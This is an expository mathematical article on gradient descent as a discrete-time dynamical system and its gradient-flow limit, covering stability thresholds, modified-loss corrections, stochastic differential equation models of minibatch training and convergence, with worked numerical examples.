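# Gradient descent as a discrete-time dynamical system and its gradient-flow limit

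## What map does gradient descent iterate, and what is gradient flow?

Gradient descent looks for a low point of a function of many variables by repeatedly stepping downhill. It is the basic procedure behind neural network training. A network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, form a vector θ. A loss function L assigns to each θ a number that measures how badly the network with those parameters fits its training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of L, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

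One step of gradient descent applies the map

G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where the positive number η, the step size or learning rate, scales the move. Training applies G over and over: θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. Once someone has chosen θ₀ and η, the whole sequence follows. A rule of this kind, which takes each state to the next, is a discrete-time dynamical system, and Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies training in exactly those terms, as the iteration of a nonlinear map.

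Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed the gradient descent step in 1847, in *Méthode générale pour la résolution des systèmes d’équations simultanées*, as a way to solve systems of equations, with the orbits of heavenly bodies in mind. He subtracted from each variable a small multiple of the corresponding partial derivative, noted that this decreases the function if the multiple is small enough, and repeated the step. He treated convergence loosely. Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, points out that Cauchy promised a fuller paper, which does not seem to exist.

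Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) remark in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that practitioners almost never compute the gradient on the full training set at each step, although full-batch gradient descent is the conceptual basis of the methods they use. Usually they estimate the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Farid (2026) explains in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that minibatches turn the deterministic map into a random dynamical system. The popular optimizer Adam also rescales each coordinate of the gradient, using a record of past gradients. The deterministic map G is the simplest case, and mathematicians have proved the most about it.

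### The limit of small steps

Rearranging the update gives (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = −∇L(θₖ). If η is a short interval of time, the left side is an average velocity, and as η shrinks to zero it becomes a derivative. The limit is a differential equation called gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Step k of gradient descent with step size η corresponds to time t = ηk on the flow, so halving η doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same time. The flow describes a particle without inertia sliding down the loss surface, always in the direction of steepest descent.

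Gradient descent can also be derived from gradient flow. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and the simplest way to approximate a solution numerically is Euler's method, which repeatedly computes the velocity at the current point and moves in a straight line at that velocity for a time η. Euler's method applied to gradient flow is exactly gradient descent, as Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) explain in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*. Each step replaces a curved piece of the flow's path with a straight one. The error in a single step is of order η², according to Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*. How these errors accumulate depends on the curvature of the loss along the path.

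If the gradient is locally Lipschitz (on any bounded region it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved), then gradient flow has exactly one solution through each starting point. The gradient of any twice continuously differentiable loss is locally Lipschitz. Because solutions are unique, two different flow paths never cross or merge, and one can run the flow backwards from any point it has reached.

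### Fixed points and their stability

A fixed point of G is a θ with G(θ) = θ. Since η is positive, this happens exactly when ∇L(θ) = 0, that is, when θ is a critical point of the loss (a minimum, a maximum or a saddle). The flow has the same fixed points as G, whatever the step size. However, a trajectory that starts close to one of these points may stay close under only one of the two.

The standard notion of stability is Lyapunov stability. A fixed point θ* is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of θ* stays within ε of it at all later steps, and unstable otherwise. The definition does not require the trajectory to converge to θ*, which matters when minima are not isolated.

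To test for stability, displace θ* by a small vector v and apply the map. To first order the gradient at θ* + v is Hv, where H is the Hessian at θ*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The displacement after one step is then approximately

v − ηHv = (I − ηH)v.

So the derivative of G at the fixed point is I − ηH. The Hessian is symmetric, and along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. If that factor exceeds 1 in absolute value for some eigenvalue, the fixed point is unstable; if all the factors are below 1 in absolute value, it is stable and nearby trajectories converge to it. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, build their analysis on this test. In terms of the Hessian, a fixed point of gradient descent is unstable when

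- some eigenvalue is negative, so that the loss curves downward in that direction, or
- some eigenvalue is greater than 2/η, so that the loss curves upward too steeply for the step size.

An eigenvalue of exactly 0 or 2/η gives a factor of absolute value 1, and then the linear test alone does not determine stability.

For gradient flow the displacement obeys dv/dt = −Hv, and its component along an eigenvector changes as e^(−λt). A negative eigenvalue again makes the point unstable, and strictly positive eigenvalues make it attracting, as Rauch proves in the lecture notes *Gradient Systems*. Attraction under the flow requires no upper bound on λ, unlike attraction under the map, which requires λ to be below 2/η. A minimum in an extremely narrow ravine therefore attracts the flow just as a minimum in a broad bowl does.

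The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the first to reach that bound, so it has its own name, the sharpness. The value 2/η is called the stability limit. Equivalently, for a loss with sharpness S, the limit on the step size is 2/S. The sharpness can be computed at any θ, not only at a critical point. Cohen and colleagues note that where it exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on the local quadratic approximation to the loss. It may behave differently on the true loss.

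### A parabola

The simplest loss with a minimum is L(x) = λx²/2 with λ > 0, whose sharpness is λ everywhere. Gradient flow solves dx/dt = −λx, so

x(t) = x₀e^(−λt).

Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so

xₖ = x₀(1 − ηλ)ᵏ.

Only the product ηλ matters for the map. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps correspond to time t = 1, and the two methods give 0.349x₀ and 0.368x₀. The map runs slightly ahead because it holds the starting velocity for the whole of each step, while the flow slows down continuously. Larger products change the behaviour in kind:

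| ηλ | Factor per step | Map after ten steps | Flow at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.349x₀ | 0.368x₀ |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.00098x₀ | 0.0000003x₀ |
| 2 | −1 | x₀ | 0.000000002x₀ |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.59x₀ | 0.0000000008x₀ |

At ηλ = 1.5 each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side at half the distance, so the iterates are x₀, −0.5x₀, 0.25x₀, −0.125x₀ and so on. They converge, and the loss falls by a factor of four at each step. At ηλ = 2.1 each step lands on the other side ten per cent further out, and the sequence diverges. The flow converges in every row. In one dimension it cannot overshoot, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where its velocity is zero.

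With many parameters and a quadratic loss, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. All directions share one step size, so the largest eigenvalue limits it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues 20 and 1, for which the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges in both directions. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89. The iterates still converge along the flat direction but oscillate more and more widely along the steep one, so gradient descent diverges.

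### Why the map can cycle and the flow cannot

Along any path of the flow the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖².

The right side is negative except at critical points, and by uniqueness a moving path never reaches a critical point in finite time. The loss therefore strictly decreases along every nonconstant path. A cycle would have to return to its starting point, and therefore to its starting loss, so there are no cycles for any differentiable loss to which the uniqueness theorem applies.

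For the map, the corresponding argument needs a condition on η. Suppose that the gradient is Lipschitz with a single constant K over the whole space. Then a standard result, the descent lemma, bounds the loss after one step:

L(G(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖².

If η < 2/K, each step lowers the loss unless the iterate is already at a critical point, so the map cannot cycle. This is no longer guaranteed when η ≥ 2/K. On the parabola with ηλ = 2, for example, the iterates alternate between x₀ and −x₀ at constant loss, which is a period-two orbit. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar object that models used in practice have no such constant K, in which case no step size, however small, satisfies the condition everywhere.

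For example, Hofmann studies the loss L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. Its gradient is x(x² − 1), and its second derivative, 3x² − 1, grows without bound. At x = √5 the gradient is 4√5, so a step with η = 0.5 leads to √5 − 2√5 = −√5, and by symmetry the next step leads back. This period-two orbit exists even though both minima are stable at this step size. There is such an orbit for every η, at x = ±√(1 + 2/η), and it lies further from 0 when η is smaller. The orbit is unstable, so a trajectory that starts near it soon leaves, but at larger step sizes losses of this sort also have attracting cycles and chaotic motion.

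The same example shows that a finite step can change where a trajectory ends up. The basin of attraction of a point is the set of starting points from which the trajectory converges to it. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) uses this definition for the map, and it applies equally to the flow. Under the flow on the two-valley loss, positive starting points go to 1 and negative ones to −1. Under gradient descent with η = 0.5, the starting point x = 2 has gradient 6 and moves by −3, straight to −1, so it belongs to the basin of the opposite valley. In general, a flow path that begins inside a bowl, below the height of its rim, stays there because the loss cannot increase along the path. A gradient descent step skips the points in between, so it can land outside the bowl.

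G is not invertible here either. It maps both 2 and −1 to −1, so the current parameters don't always determine the previous ones. Liang and Montúfar describe the map in a related problem as stretching and folding a region until it covers itself three times. The parabola at ηλ = 1 is a more extreme case, since a single step sends the entire line to 0.

Such collapses are exceptional. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that for linear networks, which apply one matrix after another with no nonlinearity between, the points that G sends into a set of measure zero (zero volume) also form a set of measure zero. Their *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (2025) extends this to networks with convolutional and attention layers, for almost all step sizes. So for these networks, G may send different points to the same point, but it does not send a region of positive volume into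 a set of zero volume.

### The smallest network with a choice of minima

Parabolas have one minimum, and the two-valley loss has two. Neural networks often have a continuum of them, and a loss with only two parameters already shows this:

L(x, y) = (1 − xy)²/2.

It is the loss of a network that multiplies its input first by x and then by y, trained on one example with input 1 and desired output 1. The update is

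x → x + η(1 − xy)y,  y → y + η(1 − xy)x.

The critical points are the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and all points with xy = 1. The origin is thus a strict saddle, a critical point at which the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The points with xy = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, and on it the loss takes its minimum value, zero. Every minimum computes the same function, since only the product xy affects the output. The minima do not have the same curvature. On the hyperbola the Hessian has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²). Its determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0 and its trace is x² + y², so its eigenvalues are

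x² + y² and 0.

The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss is flat. A small move along the hyperbola reaches another minimum, where gradient descent stays, so the original minimum can still be Lyapunov stable but does not attract a whole neighbourhood. The other eigenvalue, x² + y², is the sharpness and belongs to the direction perpendicular to the hyperbola. Its lowest value is 2, at the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and it grows without limit as one parameter becomes large and the other small. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01.

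Minima with x² + y² > 2/η are unstable under the map. For η = 0.4 the limit is 5, so the stable minima form an arc on each branch, with |x| between about 0.46 and 2.19. As η grows, the arcs shrink toward the balanced points. When η exceeds 1, even those points have sharpness above 2/η, so no minimum is stable. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that gradient descent then converges to a minimum only from a set of starting points of measure zero. Under the flow, every point of the hyperbola is stable, including (10, 0.1), which is stable under the map only if η is below about 0.02.

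If x and y start equal, they stay equal, and their common value follows the same update as gradient descent on the two-valley loss. The jump from 2 to −1 at η = 0.5 therefore becomes a jump from (2, 2) to (−1, −1), from one branch of the hyperbola to the other.

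## How closely does gradient descent follow gradient flow?

One step of gradient descent deviates from the flow by order η². Reaching a fixed time T takes T/η steps, so if these errors only added up, the total would be of order η. But each error also shifts the starting point of the next step, and that shift then grows or shrinks depending on the shape of the loss surface.

Suppose that, in the region where both trajectories move, the gradient has length at most Γ and Lipschitz constant K. The flow's acceleration is H∇L, whose length is at most KΓ, so each step adds a new error of at most η²KΓ/2. The same step multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + ηK. Summing over the k = T/η steps gives the classical bound for Euler's method:

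‖θₖ − θ(T)‖ ≤ (ηΓ/2)(e^(KT) − 1).

At a fixed T the error is proportional to η, but the constant grows exponentially with T, and on some losses the error itself grows that way. One example is L(x) = −x²/2, which curves downward everywhere. The flow takes x₀ to x₀eᵗ in time t, and gradient descent takes it to x₀(1 + η)ᵏ in k = t/η steps. With η = 0.01 and t = 10 these are about 22,026x₀ and 20,959x₀, so the gap is more than a thousand times the starting distance from 0. On the parabola x²/2, by contrast, the gap peaks near t = 1 at about 0.18ηx₀ (for small η) and then decays to 0. K equals 1 for both losses, so a bound that depends on K alone has the same exponential factor for both.

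### Curvature along the path

Elkabetz and Cohen replaced K in the exponent with a quantity that separates the two cases. Around the flow's path they draw a tube of radius ε. Let m(t) be an upper bound on minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue within ε of the flow's position at time t. Let β bound the absolute values of all Hessian eigenvalues in the tube, and let Γ bound the gradient there. If the map and the flow start at the same point, gradient descent stays within ε of the flow up to time T provided that, for every t up to T,

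ηβΓ ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(u) du) ds < ε.

The inner exponential is the factor by which an error made at time s can grow by time t. Old errors can grow where the loss curves downward in some direction, because m is positive there. If the loss curves upward in every direction, m can be negative, which makes old errors shrink. The largest eigenvalue appears only in the factor β.

If m is constant, there are three cases. For a strongly convex loss, whose smallest Hessian eigenvalue is everywhere above some positive number, a single step size keeps the map within ε of the flow forever. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the permitted step size shrinks like 1/T. If m is positive, it shrinks like e^(−mT) and soon becomes too small to be useful. The explicit condition for the strongly convex case also requires η to be below 1/β, half the stability limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover step sizes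 at which the map overshoots a minimum.

Neural network losses belong to the third case. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that with three or more layers, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue has no lower bound over the whole parameter space. Multiplying one layer by a large number and dividing another by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but can make the negative curvature arbitrarily strong.

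The flow does not visit such lopsided parameters if it starts near zero. The argument covers networks with homogeneous activations, for which multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The linear function and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, both have this property. In these networks the difference between the squared sizes of two layers stays constant along the flow, so layers that start small remain almost equal in size. For a linear network with n layers, let W be the product of the weight matrices and φ(W) the loss as a function of that product. Along a path that starts near zero, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least roughly

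−c‖∇φ(W)‖ ‖W‖^(1−2/n),

where c depends on the depth and on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Early in training W is small, and near a minimum ∇φ(W) is small, so strong negative curvature can occur only in between. With ReLU units the loss has kinks, and the bound holds only inside each smooth region.

Elkabetz and Cohen used this to prove a convergence theorem for gradient descent on deep linear networks with one output, squared loss and standardized data. The initial weights are random, small and exactly balanced between layers. With probability one over the choice of these weights, gradient descent with a small enough step size brings the loss within any chosen distance of its minimum. They first prove that gradient flow gets this close, then use the tube to extend the result to gradient descent.

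The theorem requires a tiny step size. For a three-layer network whose product W starts with norm 0.2 and at a right angle to the target, it permits η only up to about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ when the required accuracy in the loss is 0.01. The number of steps also grows exponentially with depth. Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that this growth is unavoidable in networks with a single unit per layer, but it is an open question whether it can be avoided in the wider networks the theorem covers.

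Elkabetz and Cohen trained two networks to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, one with linear activations and one with ReLU. Each had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs. The reference run used a conventional step size, η = 0.001. Further runs from the same starting point used step sizes 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, and Elkabetz and Cohen compared the runs at equal values of t = ηk. The gap between runs was small compared with the distance they had travelled, and convolutional networks gave similar results. They conclude that in simple networks gradient descent at a conventional step size is close to gradient flow.

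The evidence is indirect because Elkabetz and Cohen compared gradient descent with gradient descent at a smaller step size, not with the flow. Still, if the error at η = 0.001 were large, reducing the step size to a twentieth of that would probably have changed the results more. The small step size is a more serious limitation. At η = 0.001, the stability limit on the sharpness is 2,000, and we can expect gradient descent to agree with the flow only while the sharpness stays well below that limit. Elkabetz and Cohen note that gradient flow may not capture training with large steps.

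### The first correction

One can also look for a different flow that the map follows more closely, rather than measure the map's distance from gradient flow. Numerical analysts call this backward error analysis. *Rod Flow* (2026) traces the name to James Wilkinson's 1960s work on solving linear algebra problems by computer. Wilkinson asked which slightly altered problem a computed answer solves exactly. For gradient descent, that problem is a slightly altered version of the gradient-flow differential equation.

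The first correction takes a few lines, which *Learning the identity* (2026) sets out. Write g for ∇L(θ) and H for the Hessian at θ. Gradient flow starts with velocity −g and acceleration Hg, so after time η it has reached

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + O(η³).

Gradient descent reaches θ − ηg, without the second-order term. Now let the flow run on the loss L + ηR instead, with R still to be chosen. The extra gradient −η∇R acts for a time η, so this flow reaches

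θ − ηg − η²∇R + (η²/2)Hg + O(η³).

The second-order terms cancel if ∇R = Hg/2. Such an R exists, because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg. So R = ‖∇L‖²/4, and gradient descent follows, to the next order, the gradient flow of the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The error is now of order η³ in one step and η² over a fixed time. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) gives the same calculation for any update θ − ηU(θ) in which the matrix of first derivatives of U is symmetric, with ‖U‖² in place of ‖∇L‖².

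On the parabola λx²/2, the modified loss has gradient λ(1 + ηλ/2)x, so x decays slightly faster than under the original flow. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent reach 0.3487x₀. Over the same time, the original flow reaches 0.3679x₀ and the corrected flow reaches 0.3499x₀, so the correction removes about 93 per cent of the error.

It is more instructive on the two-parameter network with loss L(x, y) = (1 − xy)²/2. There ‖∇L‖² = 2L(x² + y²), and the modified loss is

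L · (1 + (η/2)(x² + y²)).

The modified loss has the same minima, the hyperbola xy = 1, but the path to them differs. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, while gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − xy)² at each step. For small steps, x² and y² therefore slowly move closer together, and the modified flow reproduces this effect to leading order. Since the sharpness on the hyperbola is x² + y², larger steps lead to somewhat flatter minima.

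Barrett and Dherin (2020) ran essentially this model in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. From the starting point (2.8, 3.5), a small step size gave a path close to the original flow. A moderate step size gave a longer path that was closer to the modified flow and ended at a different minimum with a smaller norm. Numerical analysts already knew the formula, and it appears in earlier work on minibatch training. Barrett and Dherin added the interpretation of the extra term as a regularizer, a penalty on steep regions that arises from training without being written into the loss. They proposed that this penalty steers networks toward flat minima and so helps them perform well on new data.

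To test the idea, Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. For each network that fitted the training data perfectly, they recorded the mean squared gradient (per parameter) at the point of highest test accuracy. Larger step sizes and larger networks gave smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps also kept more of their accuracy when random noise perturbed their parameters. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, showed the same relation between step size, gradient and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, ResNet-18's test accuracy rose by more than 12 per cent.

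These results fit the modified loss, but they are weaker evidence for it than the two-parameter experiment because they compare end states, not paths. A larger step size also has effects besides increasing the penalty. Most importantly, it lowers the stability limit, which by itself rules out the sharpest minima. The relation with network size is also partly a matter of definition, because the squared gradient is divided by the number of parameters and the coefficient is multiplied by the same number, so the penalty remains (η/4)‖∇L‖² at any size. The experiment with the explicit penalty shows that penalizing the gradient can help a network generalize, but not how much of the benefit of large steps comes from the implicit penalty.

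### Where the corrections fail

One can continue the expansion. On the parabola the map multiplies x by 1 − ηλ in a time η, and a flow that does the same must have decay rate

−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ(1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + …).

The first term is gradient flow and the second is the correction just derived. The series converges exactly when ηλ < 1. The table gives the factor by which x changes in one step, or in the corresponding time η.

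| ηλ | Map | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

When ηλ > 1, the iterates change sign at every step. Adding more correction terms to the flow cannot reproduce this, because a flow on the real line whose velocity depends only on position cannot cross its fixed point at the minimum. Under the corrected flow, convergence keeps getting faster as ηλ grows, whereas gradient descent converges more slowly as ηλ increases past 1 and fails to converge beyond 2. Barrett and Dherin therefore restrict their claim to moderate step sizes. They also point out that every local minimum of L is a local minimum of the modified loss, so the correction cannot explain why gradient descent would escape one.

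The obstacle can remain in higher dimensions. A smooth flow never turns a region into its mirror image, so the derivative of its time-η map has a positive determinant. At a fixed point of gradient descent, the derivative is I − ηH. If exactly one eigenvalue of H exceeds 1/η, the determinant is negative, and no smooth real flow in the same space can reproduce the map. The threshold 1/η is half the stability limit, so this can happen while gradient descent still converges.

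Rosca and colleagues got round the obstacle by letting the parameters take complex values. Their principal flow keeps the logarithm that the series came from. If the Hessian has eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors uᵢ, the flow is

dθ/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (∇L · uᵢ) uᵢ.

When ηλᵢ < 1 the bracket is a negative real number. When ηλᵢ > 1, the logarithm of the negative number 1 − ηλᵢ is ln(ηλᵢ − 1) + iπ, where i outside the subscripts is the square root of −1. On the parabola the solution is then

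x(t) = x₀(ηλ − 1)^(t/η) [cos(πt/η) + i sin(πt/η)].

At the times t = ηk, the imaginary part vanishes and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so the solution agrees exactly with gradient descent. Between these times, the solution moves around the minimum in the complex plane instead of passing through it. Its distance from the minimum shrinks when ηλ is between 1 and 2 and grows when ηλ exceeds 2. The solution therefore has the same stability limit as gradient descent, ηλ = 2, unlike the solutions of gradient flow and the corrected flow.

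The principal flow omits all terms that contain third or higher derivatives of L, so it is exact for quadratic losses but can be inaccurate for others. On the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimizers, Rosca and colleagues found that the flow stopped following gradient descent when the sharpness was far above 2/η. Adding the first omitted term, which involves third derivatives, restored the general course of the trajectory.

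They also computed the flow for a network fitted to random data, which was small enough for a full eigendecomposition. Over a few steps, the flow stayed closer to gradient descent than the other flows did. When the sharpness was above 2/η, its error then built up, probably because its parameters acquire imaginary parts while those of gradient descent stay real. Large networks require too much computation for this, so they used the flow to predict only the component of the gradient along the sharpest direction after the next step. Its predictions were again better than those of gradient flow and the corrected flow. They worsened at large step sizes when that component was large, as expected, because they relied on the assumption that the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors stay fixed during the step.

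The principal flow therefore describes gradient descent well over single steps and short stretches. Full-batch training of real networks often oscillates near the stability limit for long periods, and flows such as *Rod Flow* are designed for that regime.

### Random minibatches

The gradient on a minibatch equals the full gradient plus an error with mean zero. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, each step adds noise of size ησ, and over T/η steps the noise accumulates to about

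ησ√(T/η) = σ√(ηT).

This tends to zero with η, so in the limit of small steps, minibatch training also follows gradient flow on the full loss. The general theory of such limits is called stochastic approximation. Lennart Ljung in the 1970s and Michel Benaïm in the 1990s used the differential equation to study the long-run behavior of noisy iterations whose step size decreases over time.

Ankirchner and Perko (2024) show that, for a constant step size η, the average over many runs of any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters at time T differs from its value on the flow by an amount proportional to η. A single run differs from the flow by a larger amount, of order √η, but in random directions that largely cancel in the average.

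To describe the spread of the runs one needs a stochastic differential equation, a flow with continual random kicks. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, derived two of them. The simpler one is

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient and W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The second has the same noise but replaces L by the modified loss L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². For averages over runs, the first has an error of order η and the second an error of order η². *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) generalizes these theorems.

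Perko (2025) emphasizes in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* that, surprisingly, the simpler equation is of no higher order than plain gradient flow. The variance of the runs is itself of order η, so leaving it out adds only an error of order η to the averages. Gaining an order requires both the noise and the correction to the loss. Perko therefore compared the constants in front of η for linear regression. The stochastic equations were usually more accurate than gradient flow, because the data contained noise that no linear model could fit. The ranking depended on the batch size and on how heavy-tailed the input features were.

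Li, Tai and E give a fully solvable example with two training losses, (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1, whose average is x². Each step picks one at random, so x becomes (1 − 2η)x plus or minus 2η. The mean decays to zero, and the variance settles at η/(1 − η). Their second-order equation gives η/(1 + η). At η = 0.005 these are 0.00503 and 0.00498, while gradient flow has no variance. The equation also separates training into two phases. Starting from x = 1, descent dominates for about 264 steps, and after that the random fluctuations are larger than the remaining distance to the minimum.

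### Does the stochastic equation hold at practical step sizes?

The theorems of Li, Tai and E concern the limit of small η and do not guarantee accuracy at the step sizes used in practice. Simulating the equation directly for a real network would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at many closely spaced times. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, introduced a method that requires less computation. They replace each update with l smaller ones of size η/l, and compute each small update from a weighted combination of two minibatches, with weights that amplify the noise just enough to preserve its total effect. This is ordinary minibatch training when l = 1, and as l grows it converges to the simpler stochastic equation with the original η still in the noise term. If the results hardly change with l,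 the equation is a good model of training.

Li, Malladi and Arora trained PreResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With batch size 128 and η = 0.8, the validation accuracy curve changed little as l increased. They then multiplied the batch size and η by eight, to 1,024 and 6.4. Scaling both by the same factor leaves ηΣ, and therefore the equation, unchanged, and many practitioners follow this scaling rule when they enlarge batches. At the larger values, the curves converged to a limit that differed from the curve for ordinary training. The researchers also proved that, for networks with normalization layers, the approximation breaks down when the squared length of the full gradient is too large relative to the noise late in training. Measurements from a single run with small batches predicted fairly well where the scaling rule would fail.

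In another of their experiments, full-batch gradient descent reached 75.5 per cent test accuracy and minibatch training reached 89.4 per cent. Replacing the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance gave 89.3 per cent. Evidently the noise mattered a great deal in this setting, but its exact distribution made hardly any difference. From the runs with different l, they also concluded that the discreteness of the steps is not essential to how well such networks generalize.

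Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached the opposite conclusion. They start from the fact that practitioners do not draw minibatches independently. They shuffle the data, divide it into m minibatches and use each one once per pass, or epoch. After one epoch the first-order terms add up to exactly −mη∇L, whatever the order of the minibatches, so to first order there is no noise. The order matters only in the terms in η², where each minibatch's gradient is slightly altered by the updates before it. Averaging over all orders, in which every sequence has a partner that runs in reverse, Smith and colleagues found that the mean position after an epoch follows gradient flow on

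L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

where Lₖ is the loss on the k-th minibatch. This equals the earlier modified loss plus η/4 times the average squared difference between a minibatch gradient and the full gradient. The penalty therefore falls both on steep regions and on regions where the minibatches disagree. If the minibatches disagree strongly, its size depends mainly on the ratio of step size to batch size.

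The derivation requires mη to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, with batches of 32 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the best step size was 1/64, which makes mη about 24. The formula is therefore only a heuristic there, but it has strong experimental support. A Wide-ResNet (another image classifier) trained with the small step size 1/512 generalized better when they added the penalty explicitly, and the best coefficient for the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best step size without it. Without the penalty, the step size that maximized test accuracy was 16 times the one that maximized training accuracy, but with the penalty the same step size maximized both.

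To compare their account with the stochastic equation, they took n consecutive steps on each minibatch and divided the step size by n. For small steps, this leaves the stochastic equation unchanged but divides their penalty by n. Test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at n = 1 to 88.8 per cent at n = 16, even though they tuned the step size separately for each n.

The two groups ran different tests. Li, Malladi and Arora used a network with normalization layers and removed the discreteness while holding the noise level fixed. Smith and colleagues used a network without normalization layers, and their tuned runs differed in more than the penalty because repeated steps on one minibatch are stable only at smaller step sizes. Finite steps seem to have mattered in the second setting and not much in the first, but two families of image classifiers are too few to support a general claim either way.

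Shuffling also violates an assumption of the stochastic equations, that each step's noise is independent of the past, because a shuffled run reuses the same examples in every epoch. Perko observes that the existing approximation theorems therefore do not cover any version of shuffled training. He proposes a new equation in which later epochs repeat the first epoch's random path, possibly with its small increments in a different order. He proves that its solution converges to a point for strongly convex losses and a suitably decreasing step size, but no one has yet proved that the equation approximates shuffled training.

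## Do the parameters settle at a single point?

Bounds on the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow mostly concern a fixed time T. Whether training converges when it continues forever is a separate question, and "convergence" can mean that the loss approaches a limit, that the gradient approaches zero, or that the parameters approach a single point. If the parameters converge, the loss also converges and the gradient tends to zero, but the converse is false. On the loss L(x) = e^(−x), the flow from x = 0 is x(t) = ln(1 + t), so the loss and the gradient both tend to zero while x grows without bound.

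### What the descent lemma proves

The descent lemma, which rules out cycles when the gradient has Lipschitz constant K and η < 2/K, has a short proof. Write g for ∇L(θ) and follow the straight line θ − sg as s runs from 0 to η. Along this line the loss changes at the rate −∇L(θ − sg) · g. The gradient at θ − sg differs from g by at most Ks‖g‖, so the rate is at most −‖g‖² + Ks‖g‖². Integrating over s gives

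L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖g‖².

Again let η < 2/K, and suppose that the loss never falls below some value L_min. Adding up the decreases over the first k steps gives

η(1 − Kη/2) Σⱼ ‖∇L(θⱼ)‖² ≤ L(θ₀) − L_min.

The right side does not depend on k, so the gradient tends to zero. The loss also converges, because it never rises and is bounded below. The smallest gradient norm among the first k steps is at most a constant times 1/√k.

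The lemma doesn't establish whether the parameters settle at a single point. Step k has length η‖∇L(θₖ)‖, so the squares of the step lengths have a finite sum, but the sum of the lengths can be infinite. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum, although their squares add up to about 1.64. Similarly, for gradient flow, the integral of ‖∇L‖² over all time is finite, and on a bounded trajectory the gradient tends to zero, but the path may still be infinitely long.

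The constant K is a second weak point. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, raise the same objection to a global constant as Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar. A constant that holds in a bounded region is enough if the iterates stay there, but that has to be proved.

### A bounded path that circles forever

In 1944 the logician Haskell Curry described a surface on which steepest descent never settles at a single point. The surface has height zero on the unit circle and positive height elsewhere, and a spiral gully outside the circle winds around it infinitely many times. A path down the gully comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, traces the later "Mexican hat" functions to Curry and to a textbook by Jacob Palis and Welington de Melo.

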